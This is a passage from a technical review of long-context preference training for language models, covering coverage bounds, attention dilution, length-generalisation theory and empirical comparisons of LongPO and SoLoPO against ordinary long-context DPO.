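Coverage bounds depend on whether the training pairs contain the kind of difference that determines which response is preferred in a new pair. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features φ(x, y). In practice, these would be the inputs to a language model's final layer. The feature difference v = φ(x, y_w) − φ(x, y_l) then describes each pair.

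Let M be the average of v·vᵀ over the n training pairs, a matrix that records how much the pairs vary in each direction. If M is invertible, their bound on the reward's parameters implies that, with probability at least 1 − p, the error in the margin of a new pair with feature difference v is at most

(C/κ) · √((k + log(1/p))/n) · √(vᵀM⁻¹v)

Here k is the number of features, C is an unspecified constant, and κ becomes very small if rewards can be large. Only the last factor matters for length. It is large when v points in a direction in which the training pairs hardly differ.

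Suppose, with invented numbers, that the only two features are style and support from the passages. In the short training pairs, the average squared difference is 1 for style and 0.01 for support. The last factor in the bound is then 1 for a long pair that differs by 1 only in style, and 10 for a long pair that differs by 1 only in support. Because the bound shrinks as 1/√n, the same guarantee for the second pair requires 100 times as many short training pairs.

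To use the bound, a developer must measure the features of long pairs and check how well the short pairs cover them, which requires no labels. This check could also help decide which long pairs people should label, since Zhu and colleagues point out that the most informative comparisons are those whose feature difference is poorly covered so far. That could be valuable with only 1,000 expensive judgements to collect. The absolute size of the bound is much less useful, because 1/κ is about 150 if rewards can reach 5 in either direction.

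Zhu and colleagues also show that poor coverage can harm a policy trained with a reward model. In their example with four possible answers, the policy that maximises the estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons are used to estimate the reward. If a penalty for poor coverage is subtracted from each estimate, the loss shrinks towards zero with more data. A similar penalty on long prompts might stop a policy from exploiting estimated rewards for answers unlike those in the short training pairs.

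The main weakness is the assumption that the features are adequate at both lengths. If the language model hasn't found the relevant passages, its features contain no information about support, so no linear function of them equals the true reward and the theorem doesn't apply. Coverage can describe errors from weighting the evidence badly, but not errors from failing to find it.

### Separating the search from the judgement

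Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, offer a way to separate these two failures, although they developed it for another purpose. By "context" they mean something a prompt leaves unstated, such as whether the person asking a medical question is a doctor. Let Δ be the ideal margin between two answers and write a hat for the model's estimates. If c is the true context and ĉ the one that the model infers, then

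|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the error the model would make if it were given the true context. The second is the change in the model's margin when it uses the inferred context instead. When several contexts are possible, the bound weights the first error by each context's probability. It then adds the errors in the model's probabilities, weighted by the margins involved.

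The inequality also holds if c stands for the relevant passages in a long prompt and ĉ for what the model has extracted from it, though Pitis and colleagues don't apply it this way. In the example of *The Collegian*, suppose the ideal margin is 2. The reward model gives a margin of 1.5 when it has both passages, but −0.5 when it has found the university and missed the founding year. The error in judgement is at most 0.5, the error from searching is 2, and the total error is 2.5.

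The second term depends on the model's margin with the right passages, m_short, and its margin with the passages it actually used, m_long. We can't tell which passages a discriminative reward model used, but we can see their effect in its score. The second term is therefore |m_short − m_long|, which equals |δ(y_w) − δ(y_l)|, the quantity in the slope bound.

Pitis and colleagues also built more than 20,000 paired examples in which the preferred answer depends on an added context, a short description of a criterion or situation. A model that doesn't use this context can do no better than chance. Existing models did better with the context but sometimes failed to use it fully. A reward model that misses an explicit criterion in a short prompt is unlikely to do better when the relevant passage is among forty others.

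### Why would rewards shift more in a longer context?

None of these bounds gives the size of the reward shift. Attention gives one reason to expect the shift to grow with length. A language model uses the softmax function to turn token scores into positive weights that add up to one. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, the weight on every item must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. The scores do stay within such limits for any attention head that covers the whole input, provided that the vocabulary is finite. In an experiment with a model trained on at most 16 items, the weights also spread out as the number of items grew.

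Suppose one decisive token has a score 8 points above every other token's. In a context of n tokens, its weight is e⁸/(e⁸ + n − 1), which is 93% for 240 tokens, 37% for 5,040 and 6% for 50,000. A simple reward model might compute the margin as 2.7 times this weight for the evidence, minus 0.5 for style because the wrong answer is more fluent. The margin would be 2.0 at 240 tokens, 0.5 at 5,040 and −0.35 at 50,000, so the model would prefer the wrong answer in the longest context. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits the finding by Sun and colleagues that more margins shrink as contexts grow.

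The theorem is about attention weights, not rewards. A real model has many layers and heads, and a later layer could amplify a weak signal. If the gap between scores is wide enough, the weights could also stay concentrated at every length developers care about. With a gap of 15 points, the decisive token would still have 98% of the weight at 50,000 tokens. The result therefore gives a plausible mechanism and a limit for extremely long inputs, but it doesn't determine how much accuracy a reward model loses at 32K tokens.

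Developers can counteract the spreading by multiplying scores by the logarithm of the context length, n. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, analyse a version that scales the part of the score that depends on a nearby token's position. If that part is b before scaling, the token's weight relative to all other tokens combined is roughly n^b to n. With n = 10,000, the nearby token gets about 1% of the total weight if b = 0.5, half if b = 1, and 99% if b = 1.5. They note that without such scaling, if the model's parameters are bounded, the influence of any fixed number of recent tokens falls towards zero as the input grows. In a reward model the recent tokens are usually the end of the answer, so a very long prompt might reduce the influence of the answer as well as the evidence.

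### What theorems about length generalisation prove

A separate body of theory asks when a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn from short inputs and stay accurate on inputs of any length. Izzo and colleagues describe an earlier proof by Huang and colleagues that this eventually happens for certain tasks once the training inputs are long enough. That proof gives no figure for "long enough". Izzo and colleagues supply one for an idealised transformer with a single layer, unlimited context and limited numerical precision. If two such transformers agree within ε on all inputs of up to N tokens, they agree within a constant multiple of ε on inputs of any length, where N is of the order of

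max{2^(q/g), L² · P⁷ · V⁶ · τ²/ε²}

Here q is the number of bits of precision, g is the smallest gap between different attention scores, L depends on the size of the model's weights, P is the period with which position information repeats, V is the vocabulary size, and τ is the range over which relative position matters.

The proof works by simulation. For every long input, Izzo and colleagues construct a short one in which the tokens that receive attention appear in nearly the same proportions. Each transformer produces nearly the same output on the short input as on the long one, so if the two transformers' outputs match on all short inputs, they must nearly match on the long one as well.

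The first transformer could be the ideal reward and the second the trained reward model. The formula would then show which tasks need longer training inputs, such as those that depend on relative position over a wider range. But N is far too large to be practical. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, V⁶ alone is about 10²⁸. The theorem also requires the two transformers to agree on all short inputs, whereas preference training uses only a sample. A second theorem covers transformers with two layers, far fewer than the dozens in real language models.

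Length generalisation differs from SoLoPO's comparison of x_short and x_long. The short input in the simulation argument keeps the mix of tokens that receive attention, which may include a lot of padding, while x_short contains no padding. A model could therefore generalise perfectly from shorter padded prompts to longer ones and still give different rewards with and without padding. If the idea carries over to reward models, short training prompts should contain distractors in roughly the proportion expected in long ones.

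*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) proves guarantees for multi-layer, fixed-precision transformers that depend on both the number of training examples and their length. It finds that increasing the length can be exponentially more efficient than adding examples, and its experiments support this. This fits the guess that a few thousand long preference pairs could achieve what a very large number of short ones can't. However, these results are for learning a definite function of a string, whereas preference labels contain errors and the relevant function may be much more complicated.

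*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) cites growing evidence that model size and the number of training examples often don't determine whether a model generalises to longer inputs. Its guarantees leave out the details of gradient-based training, which are very hard to analyse, so they don't show that ordinary training finds the model they describe. According to *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), transformers trained from scratch appear unable to generalise to longer inputs on most algorithmic tasks, and even ideal training might require impractically long inputs.

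None of these theorems was proved for reward models. A discriminative reward model is a transformer that outputs a number, so parts of the theory could apply to it if someone showed that human preferences are among the functions covered. Theory developed for preference training can leave out length. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024) bounds the share of new pairs that DPO's implicit reward misranks after a limited amount of training by 2KQ²e^(−Q/45), where K is the number of distinct values in the data and Q is the number of examples in each cluster. The paper's set-up defines prompt length, but the bound doesn't include it and assumes that new prompts follow the training distribution.

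## How well do training methods that link short and long contexts work?

A policy usually answers long prompts better after training that links short and long contexts than after ordinary training on long preference pairs. SoLoPO, the best-tested of these methods, beat ordinary long-context training with all three preference losses that Sun and colleagues tried, and cut run time by 42% on contexts of 8K tokens. But the gains range from less than 1 point to 10, and they were measured on the policy's own answers. No one seems to have tried the method on a separately trained reward model.

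### Three ways to reuse a short context

Good preference pairs are easier to get from a short context, where models make fewer mistakes. The methods differ in how they carry those pairs over to the long prompt:

| Method | Chosen answer written from | Rejected answer written from | Preference loss computed on | Link between the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand-long | short prompt | short prompt | long prompt | the answers |
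| LongPO | short prompt | long prompt | long prompt | the answers and the reference probabilities |
| SoLoPO | short prompt | short prompt | short prompt | reward alignment |

Expand-long training is the simplest of these methods. In the *Collegian* example, the model reads two passages and writes one answer ending in 1960 and another ending in "No answer". Training then presents the same two answers after forty-two passages and applies an ordinary preference loss such as DPO. This method pads the context as LongRM does, but it trains a policy. Sun and colleagues also count LongPO and LOGO, Tang and colleagues' earlier method, as versions of this design because both compute the preference loss on the long prompt.

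### LongPO's changed reward

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongPO*, start from a weakness of DPO. Its KL penalty keeps the policy close to what the reference policy would write for the same prompt. If the reference policy handles long prompts badly, the penalty holds the new policy to a bad standard. They therefore compare the policy's answers to the long prompt with the reference policy's answers to the short one, and maximise

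E[r(x_long, y)] − β KL(π_θ(y|x_long) || π_ref(y|x_short))

The derivation then follows DPO's. The policy that maximises this objective is

π_r(y|x_long) = (1/Z(x_long, x_short)) · π_ref(y|x_short) · exp(r(x_long, y)/β)

and taking logarithms gives the changed reward:

r(x_long, y) = β log[π_r(y|x_long)/π_ref(y|x_short)] + β log Z(x_long, x_short)

The partition function now depends on two prompts, but both answers share them, so it still cancels in the margin. LongPO applies the logistic ranking loss to

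β log[π_θ(y_w|x_long)/π_ref(y_w|x_short)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x_long)/π_ref(y_l|x_short)]

This changes training from the first step. Ordinary DPO starts with a margin of zero on every pair because the policy and the reference are the same model, whereas LongPO usually starts with a negative margin. In an invented example that isn't from the paper, the chosen answer has a log-probability of −40 given the short prompt and −60 given the long one. The rejected answer, which the model wrote from the long prompt, has log-probabilities of −70 and −45 respectively. With β = 0.1, the initial margin is 0.1 × (−20 − 25) = −4.5, and the pair gets a weight of 0.99 in the gradient instead of 0.5. Training therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the longer context has changed the model's answers most. When the margin reaches zero, the policy favours the chosen answer on the long prompt exactly as strongly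 as the reference policy did on the short one.

### What LongPO achieved

Chen and colleagues' data need no human labels. They took books, scientific papers and code of 64K to 128K tokens, picked random chunks of up to 32K tokens, and had the model write questions about each chunk. The model's answer from the chunk becomes the chosen answer, and its answer from the whole document becomes the rejected one. No step checks that the chosen answer is better, and Sun and colleagues suggest this may limit the method's performance. The longest "short" chunks, at 32K tokens, are also about four times as long as the long contexts in SoLoPO's training data.

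LongPO's full loss adds next-token prediction on the whole long sequence to a preference term, which has a weight of only 0.01. Removing the next-token term made long-context performance significantly worse, so part of LongPO's benefit comes from further training on long text.

These are the results for policies trained at 128K tokens. ∞Bench uses texts of more than 100K tokens, and LongBench-Chat scores run from 0 to 10:

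| Policy | Training | ∞Bench | RULER | LongBench-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | none | 13.8 | 66.4 | 4.10 |
| | SFT | 30.0 | 73.2 | 4.25 |
| | DPO | 25.6 | 65.6 | 4.08 |
| | LongPO | 39.3 | 86.1 | 5.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 27.1 | 72.2 | 5.80 |
| | LongPO | 40.5 | 81.6 | 5.75 |

The DPO policy trained on the same pairs with the same settings as LongPO, but took its reference probabilities from the long prompt. LongPO's lead of 14 points on ∞Bench and 20 on RULER is therefore good evidence that changing the reference helped. Mistral also kept its short-context ability under LongPO, scoring 60.0 on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 59.2 before. Chen and colleagues report that it lost 10 to 20 points on most tasks under SFT and DPO. Such a large loss isn't typical of DPO on long pairs. In the SoLoPO experiments, which used much shorter contexts, long DPO did not lower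 short-context scores on average.

The gains on Qwen2.5-7B depend heavily on length. These are its averages over all 13 RULER tasks:

| Training | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 92.1 | 91.6 | 87.7 | 69.0 | 24.5 |
| LongPO | 94.5 | 91.7 | 91.3 | 87.0 | 82.7 | 75.4 |

LongPO made practically no difference up to 32K tokens, the length of Qwen's original pretraining window. All the improvement came at longer lengths. Chen and colleagues also changed a setting of the position encoding, so some of the improvement probably came from extending the window.

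LongPO does poorly in Sun and colleagues' tests, which mostly stay within 32K tokens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LongPO on their own data, and it scored 43.7 on questions from LongBenchV1, a test with real documents, and 52.2 on RULER questions. Ordinary long DPO scored 46.9 and 62.2. The LongPO checkpoint that Chen and colleagues released scored 32.9 and 45.9, close to the untrained model's 34.4 and 44.0. LongPO seems mainly to make a longer window usable and to do much less for a model's use of the window it already has, which helps explain its poor results in these tests.

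### SoLoPO's two-part loss

SoLoPO computes the preference loss only on the short prompt. A second term then penalises any change in the chosen answer's reward when the context grows:

L = −E[log σ(r(x_short, y_w) − r(x_short, y_l) − γ)] + α · E|r(x_short, y_w) − r(x_long, y_w)|

The target margin γ is zero except in SimPO, and α sets the weight of reward alignment. The ORPO version adds a next-token loss on the chosen answer. In the running example from the sections on theory, the chosen and rejected answers have rewards of 2 and 0 with the short prompt, and 1.5 and 0.3 with the long one. The preference loss is 0.127 and the alignment term is 0.5, so with α = 1 the total is 0.627, which doesn't include any penalty for the rejected answer's rise from 0 to 0.3.

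Sun and colleagues describe this as splitting a long-context task into two skills. The preference loss trains the policy to reason from relevant text, and reward alignment trains it to find that text among distractors. If a policy gives the answer 1960 the same probability whether it sees two passages or forty-two, it has presumably found the two relevant ones.

The alignment term depends on how each method defines its reward:

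- DPO: β · |log π_θ(y_w|x_short) − log π_θ(y_w|x_long)|
- SimPO: (β/|y_w|) · |log π_θ(y_w|x_short) − log π_θ(y_w|x_long)|
- ORPO: |log o(y_w|x_short) − log o(y_w|x_long)|, where o = π_θ/(1 − π_θ) is the odds of the answer

If the log-probability of a 100-token chosen answer falls from −40 to −60 as the context grows, the term is 2 for DPO and 0.4 for SimPO, using Sun and colleagues' β values of 0.1 and 2 respectively. For ORPO it is about 0.51, if π_θ is the average probability per token, as is usual. The same α therefore has a different effect in each method.

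Sun and colleagues made 5,000 training examples from MuSiQue questions, with the 1,100-token and 7,500-token contexts described earlier. For each short prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 32 answers with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers used a string match against the reference answer to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, then picked one of each at random. They dropped questions that the model always or never got right. For ordinary long-context training, they did the same with answers written from the long prompts, using the same questions as far as possible.

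### Why align only the chosen answer?

The general form of the loss aligns the rewards of both the chosen and rejected answers, but the recommended version leaves out the rejected answer, which may not use the context at all. If a policy assigns "No answer" the same probability after the short and long prompts, this doesn't show that it has located any passage.

Aligning the rejected answer could also do harm. The model wrote it from the short prompt, so it is usually less probable given the long one. Reward alignment then raises its probability given the long prompt, and no other part of the loss directly lowers that probability. For the chosen answer, the same increase is what the developer wants. Alignment might instead lower the chosen answer's probability given the short prompt, but the preference loss counteracts that.

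Sun and colleagues found that aligning only the chosen answer gave better policies than aligning both the chosen and rejected answers, with every loss they tried. Aligning both still beat ordinary long-context training, except with DPO, where it did slightly worse. During ORPO training, aligning only the chosen answer gave larger implicit reward margins on the long prompts, while aligning both temporarily raised the probability of the rejected answer.

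The larger margins are encouraging because the theorem doesn't cover this version, in which nothing directly stops the rejected answer's reward from rising on long prompts. In this experiment, that reward stayed lower than when Sun and colleagues aligned both answers, so what the policy learned about bad answers from short pairs evidently carried over to some extent. But the margins come from training and may not hold for other tasks or much longer contexts.

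### SoLoPO against ordinary long-context training

The fairest comparison is with a policy trained by the same preference method on long pairs. All scores are for the policies' answers, and the ± figures give the standard deviation over five evaluation runs:

| Policy | Loss | LongBenchV1, long pairs | LongBenchV1, SoLoPO | RULER, long pairs | RULER, SoLoPO | LongBenchV2, long pairs | LongBenchV2, SoLoPO |
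|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 46.9 | 47.8 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 29.7 ± 0.7 | 35.2 ± 1.2 |
| | SimPO | 44.6 | 48.4 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 25.4 ± 0.3 | 31.0 ± 1.3 |
| | ORPO | 45.3 | 49.5 | 55.1 | 65.1 | 26.6 ± 1.2 | 33.2 ± 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 45.4 | 46.3 | 58.9 | 61.3 | 32.1 ± 1.1 | 34.7 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DPO | 51.6 | 52.5 | 67.6 | 68.5 | – | – |
| | SimPO | 51.4 | 52.0 | 64.2 | 66.7 | – | – |
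| | ORPO | 50.8 | 52.8 | 62.0 | 66.5 | – | – |

On LongBenchV1, SoLoPO improves the 7B policy by 0.9 points with DPO, 3.8 with SimPO and 4.2 with ORPO. Sun and colleagues report improvements of 0.9, 4.3 and 10.9, but the last two are relative to short-context training, which did worse.

Even the smaller figures need some caution, because Sun and colleagues used LongBenchV1 scores to choose the best checkpoint of every policy. They also used these scores to tune SoLoPO's α, a parameter that ordinary training doesn't have. This extra tuning gives SoLoPO a small advantage on the benchmark, which could explain its 0.9-point gain with DPO.

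The ORPO baseline has a worse problem. In the latest preprint, the 7B policies trained with ordinary ORPO have exactly the same LongBenchV1 scores as those trained with SFT, on all six tasks and for both short and long training. Their RULER scores differ, so they are not the same models. Someone probably copied the SFT rows by mistake, in which case the 4.2-point gain has no valid baseline.

RULER was not used to choose checkpoints. SoLoPO's average gain on it is 0.6 points with DPO, 6.4 with SimPO and 10.0 with ORPO, but the gain depends on context length. At 4K tokens, SoLoPO with DPO scores 66.4, well below long DPO's 71.0, but at 32K it leads by 57.7 to 53.2. With SimPO and ORPO, SoLoPO leads by 11 to 12 points at 32K. Reward alignment thus seems to slow the decline with length, as intended, although RULER closely resembles the training data.

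LongBenchV2 is the most convincing test, because it is less like the training data and its documents are often far longer than the training contexts. SoLoPO leads by 5.5 to 6.6 points on the 7B policy. On documents of more than 128K words, its DPO version scores 35.0, compared with 27.6 for long DPO. With every loss, SoLoPO also improves on the untrained model's 29.3, which ordinary long training did not do.

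The ± figures understate the uncertainty, because they only reflect randomness in how a policy answers the same questions. LongBenchV2 has 503 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points. A single lead of 5.5 points could just about be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for three such leads, although all three were measured on the same questions.

The gains are smaller for the other models. Llama-3.1-8B improves by 0.9 points on LongBenchV1 and 2.4 on RULER. Sun and colleagues suggest that Llama, which has a 128K-token context window, may already use 32K tokens well. On the 14B policy, SoLoPO's lead on LongBenchV1 is 0.6 to 2.0 points. The paper reports an average of 53.4 for SoLoPO with DPO, but the average of the two underlying scores is 52.5, which halves the lead. These results don't show how much SoLoPO would help a current frontier model, which uses long contexts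 far better than any of these models.

SoLoPO does little harm on short prompts. The untrained 7B model averages 48.6 on five standard short-context tests, and the SoLoPO policies score 48.1 with DPO, 49.0 with SimPO and 48.8 with ORPO. The drop with DPO is mostly in mathematics, where the score falls from 36.9 to 35.6.

### Is reward alignment responsible?

SoLoPO's policies read both versions of each prompt, so a higher score could come from the alignment term or from the mix of lengths. Expand-long training is a useful comparison because it uses the same answers and the same long prompts. Sun and colleagues compared the two on NIAH-Plus, which hides the evidence for a question at different depths in contexts of up to 128K tokens:

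| Policy | Loss | Untrained | Short pairs | Expand-long | SoLoPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 44.1 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| | SimPO | 44.1 | 57.2 | 52.7 | 66.5 |
| | ORPO | 44.1 | 52.1 | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 32.4 | 37.5 | 43.1 | 48.4 |

SoLoPO scores 2 to 14 points higher than expand-long training. Training on short pairs alone gives between a third and two thirds of SoLoPO's improvement, which is consistent with the partial carry-over found earlier. For Llama, SoLoPO's lead over expand-long training comes almost entirely from questions about several documents, where SoLoPO scores 53.0 and expand-long training scores 42.6. The two methods score almost the same on questions about one document.

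The SoLoPO experiments lack a control that applies the ordinary preference loss to both the short and the long version of every pair, with no alignment term. If SoLoPO beat this too, its advantage would have to come from reward alignment. The mixed training in *LongReward* worked well for policies, so the control might perform nearly as well as SoLoPO. But it would take more compute, so SoLoPO would still be the better choice in practice if the two performed equally.

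Sun and colleagues also changed the alignment term for ORPO, replacing the difference in log-odds with a difference in log-probabilities. The policy did much worse on both LongBenchV1 and RULER, and they conclude that aligning the reward directly matters. However, the different shapes of the two functions may be enough to explain the result. If an answer's average token probability falls from 95% to 90%, the log-probability changes by only 0.05 but the log-odds change by 0.75, so the original term has a much stronger effect on answers that the policy already finds likely.

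### How much compute does it save?

Ordinary preference training runs two long sequences per pair, one for each answer. SoLoPO runs two short sequences and one long one. If the long context has N tokens, the short one has ρN, and compute grows with the square of length, the costs are 2N² and (2ρ² + 1)N². The speed-up is then

2/(2ρ² + 1)

When the short context is 15% as long as the long one (ρ = 0.15), as in the training data, ordinary training takes 1.91 times as much compute as SoLoPO. This figure can never exceed 2, and SoLoPO saves compute only if the short context is less than about 71% as long as the long one. The saving comes from leaving the rejected answer out of the alignment. Aligning both answers would take (2ρ² + 2)N² compute for a long context of length N, which is always more than ordinary training takes.

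The formula is optimistic at moderate lengths because only attention grows with the square of length. Much of a language model's compute grows in proportion to length, and for that part the speed-up is 2/(2ρ + 1). With a short context of 1K tokens and a long one of 8K, the two formulas give 1.94 and 1.60. The measured figure lies between them. Sun and colleagues trained the 7B policy with ORPO on four A100 GPUs, which took 145 minutes with ordinary training and 84 minutes with SoLoPO, a speed-up of 1.74 or a 42% cut in run time. At 4K tokens the cut was only 8%, and at 12K it was 39%. (The main text gives the 39% for 16K, but ordinary training ran out of memory at that length.)

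SoLoPO also needs less memory. With the same hardware and settings, it could train on contexts of up to 19K tokens, compared with 9K for ordinary training. Training the 14B policy took about 170 minutes instead of 248. These times exclude sampling answers. SoLoPO should save more time there, because the model generates all 32 answers from a short prompt.

When ρ is 100%, as in translating a whole document, there is no gain. The formula gives a speed-up factor of two thirds, which would be a slowdown, but it counts a third sequence that nobody would need to run, because the alignment term is zero and SoLoPO is then ordinary preference training. For such tasks, Sun and colleagues suggest compressing the model's internal representations instead of the text, but they haven't tested this.

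### How closely does the training follow the theorem?

SoLoPO leaves out the rejected answer and also weights its terms differently from the bound that inspired it. Multiplying the bound by 3 gives a loss in which both the short-context margin and the reward shift carry a factor of 3. In the experiments, Sun and colleagues used the preference loss without this factor and tuned α. The best values of α on the 7B policy were 3 for DPO and 1 for SimPO and ORPO, while the best value for ORPO on Llama was 4.

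With α = 1 and a short-context margin of zero, both versions of the loss have a gradient twice as large for the reward shift as for the margin. At a margin of 1, this ratio rises to 21 for the theoretical loss but only 3.7 for the practical one, so the practical loss continues to train preferences for longer. The bound is too loose to show which version is better.

A more important difference arises for DPO, whose implicit reward contains the reference policy's log-probability. Sun and colleagues drop this log-probability from the alignment term, arguing that it is constant and plays no part in differentiation. But dropping it moves the minimum, because the constant is inside an absolute value rather than simply added to the loss.

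Let u be the amount by which the chosen answer's log-probability falls under the policy when the context grows, and c the corresponding fall under the reference policy. If we ignore the partition functions, aligning implicit rewards means minimising β|u − c|, which is zero when u = c. Sun and colleagues instead use the term β|u|, which is zero when u = 0.

In the earlier example, the chosen answer's log-probability falls from −40 to −60. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so u and c are both 20. True reward alignment would already be perfect, and the true term would penalise any change in u. If the policy gets better at using the long context and u falls to 5, the true term rises from 0 to 1.5, while the simplified term falls from 2 to 0.5.

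The shortcut therefore probably improves the method, since it encourages the policy to restore the probability that the answer lost when the prompt was padded. But with DPO it aligns probabilities, not rewards. If u reaches zero, the implicit reward of the chosen answer is 2 higher given the long prompt than given the short one, which would be a large harmful shift under the bound. So the good results with DPO can't support the claim that small reward shifts make a better policy. SimPO and ORPO have no reference policy, so their terms do align rewards, and their results are more relevant to the theory.

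### Later work and separate reward models

There are few independent tests of SoLoPO. *SPELL* (2025) proposes a reinforcement learning method for long contexts and includes SoLoPO and LongPO among its baselines, both reimplemented on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the paper's own document collection. SoLoPO averaged 44.2, and SPELL outperformed it and the other baselines. Because this compares different approaches, it doesn't show whether reward alignment improves on ordinary long-context DPO.

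Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to video in *LongVPO*. They write questions about single short clips, mix in distractor clips to make a long video, and train with DPO without labels for long videos. Like Chen and colleagues, they worry about the reference model. They argue that one trained on short clips may be an inconsistent baseline for long videos, which could make DPO unstable, and they use approximate reference scores.

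All of these methods train policies, and there seems to be no published use of reward alignment in a separately trained reward model. Adapting it to a discriminative reward model would be simple. A developer would score each answer with both the short-context and long-context prompts, apply the ranking loss to the short-context scores, and penalise any difference between an answer's two scores.

The case for leaving out the rejected answer would be weaker for a discriminative reward model. It relies on the fact that answers written from a short prompt tend to become less probable given a long one, and the reward model's scores have no such built-in tendency. Aligning both answers would control the long-context margin directly, though it would take more compute than ordinary training on long pairs.

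The main danger is that a reward model can get a perfect alignment score by ignoring the context. If it scores answers by style alone, padding the prompt won't change its scores. Only the ranking loss on short prompts can prevent this, and only if the pairs can't be ranked without the passages. Some of SoLoPO's training pairs don't meet this condition. Every question in the data has an answer in its context, so a response that ends with "No answer" is always wrong, and a reward model could learn to reject it without using the passages. Pairs in which both answers give a definite year would be better.
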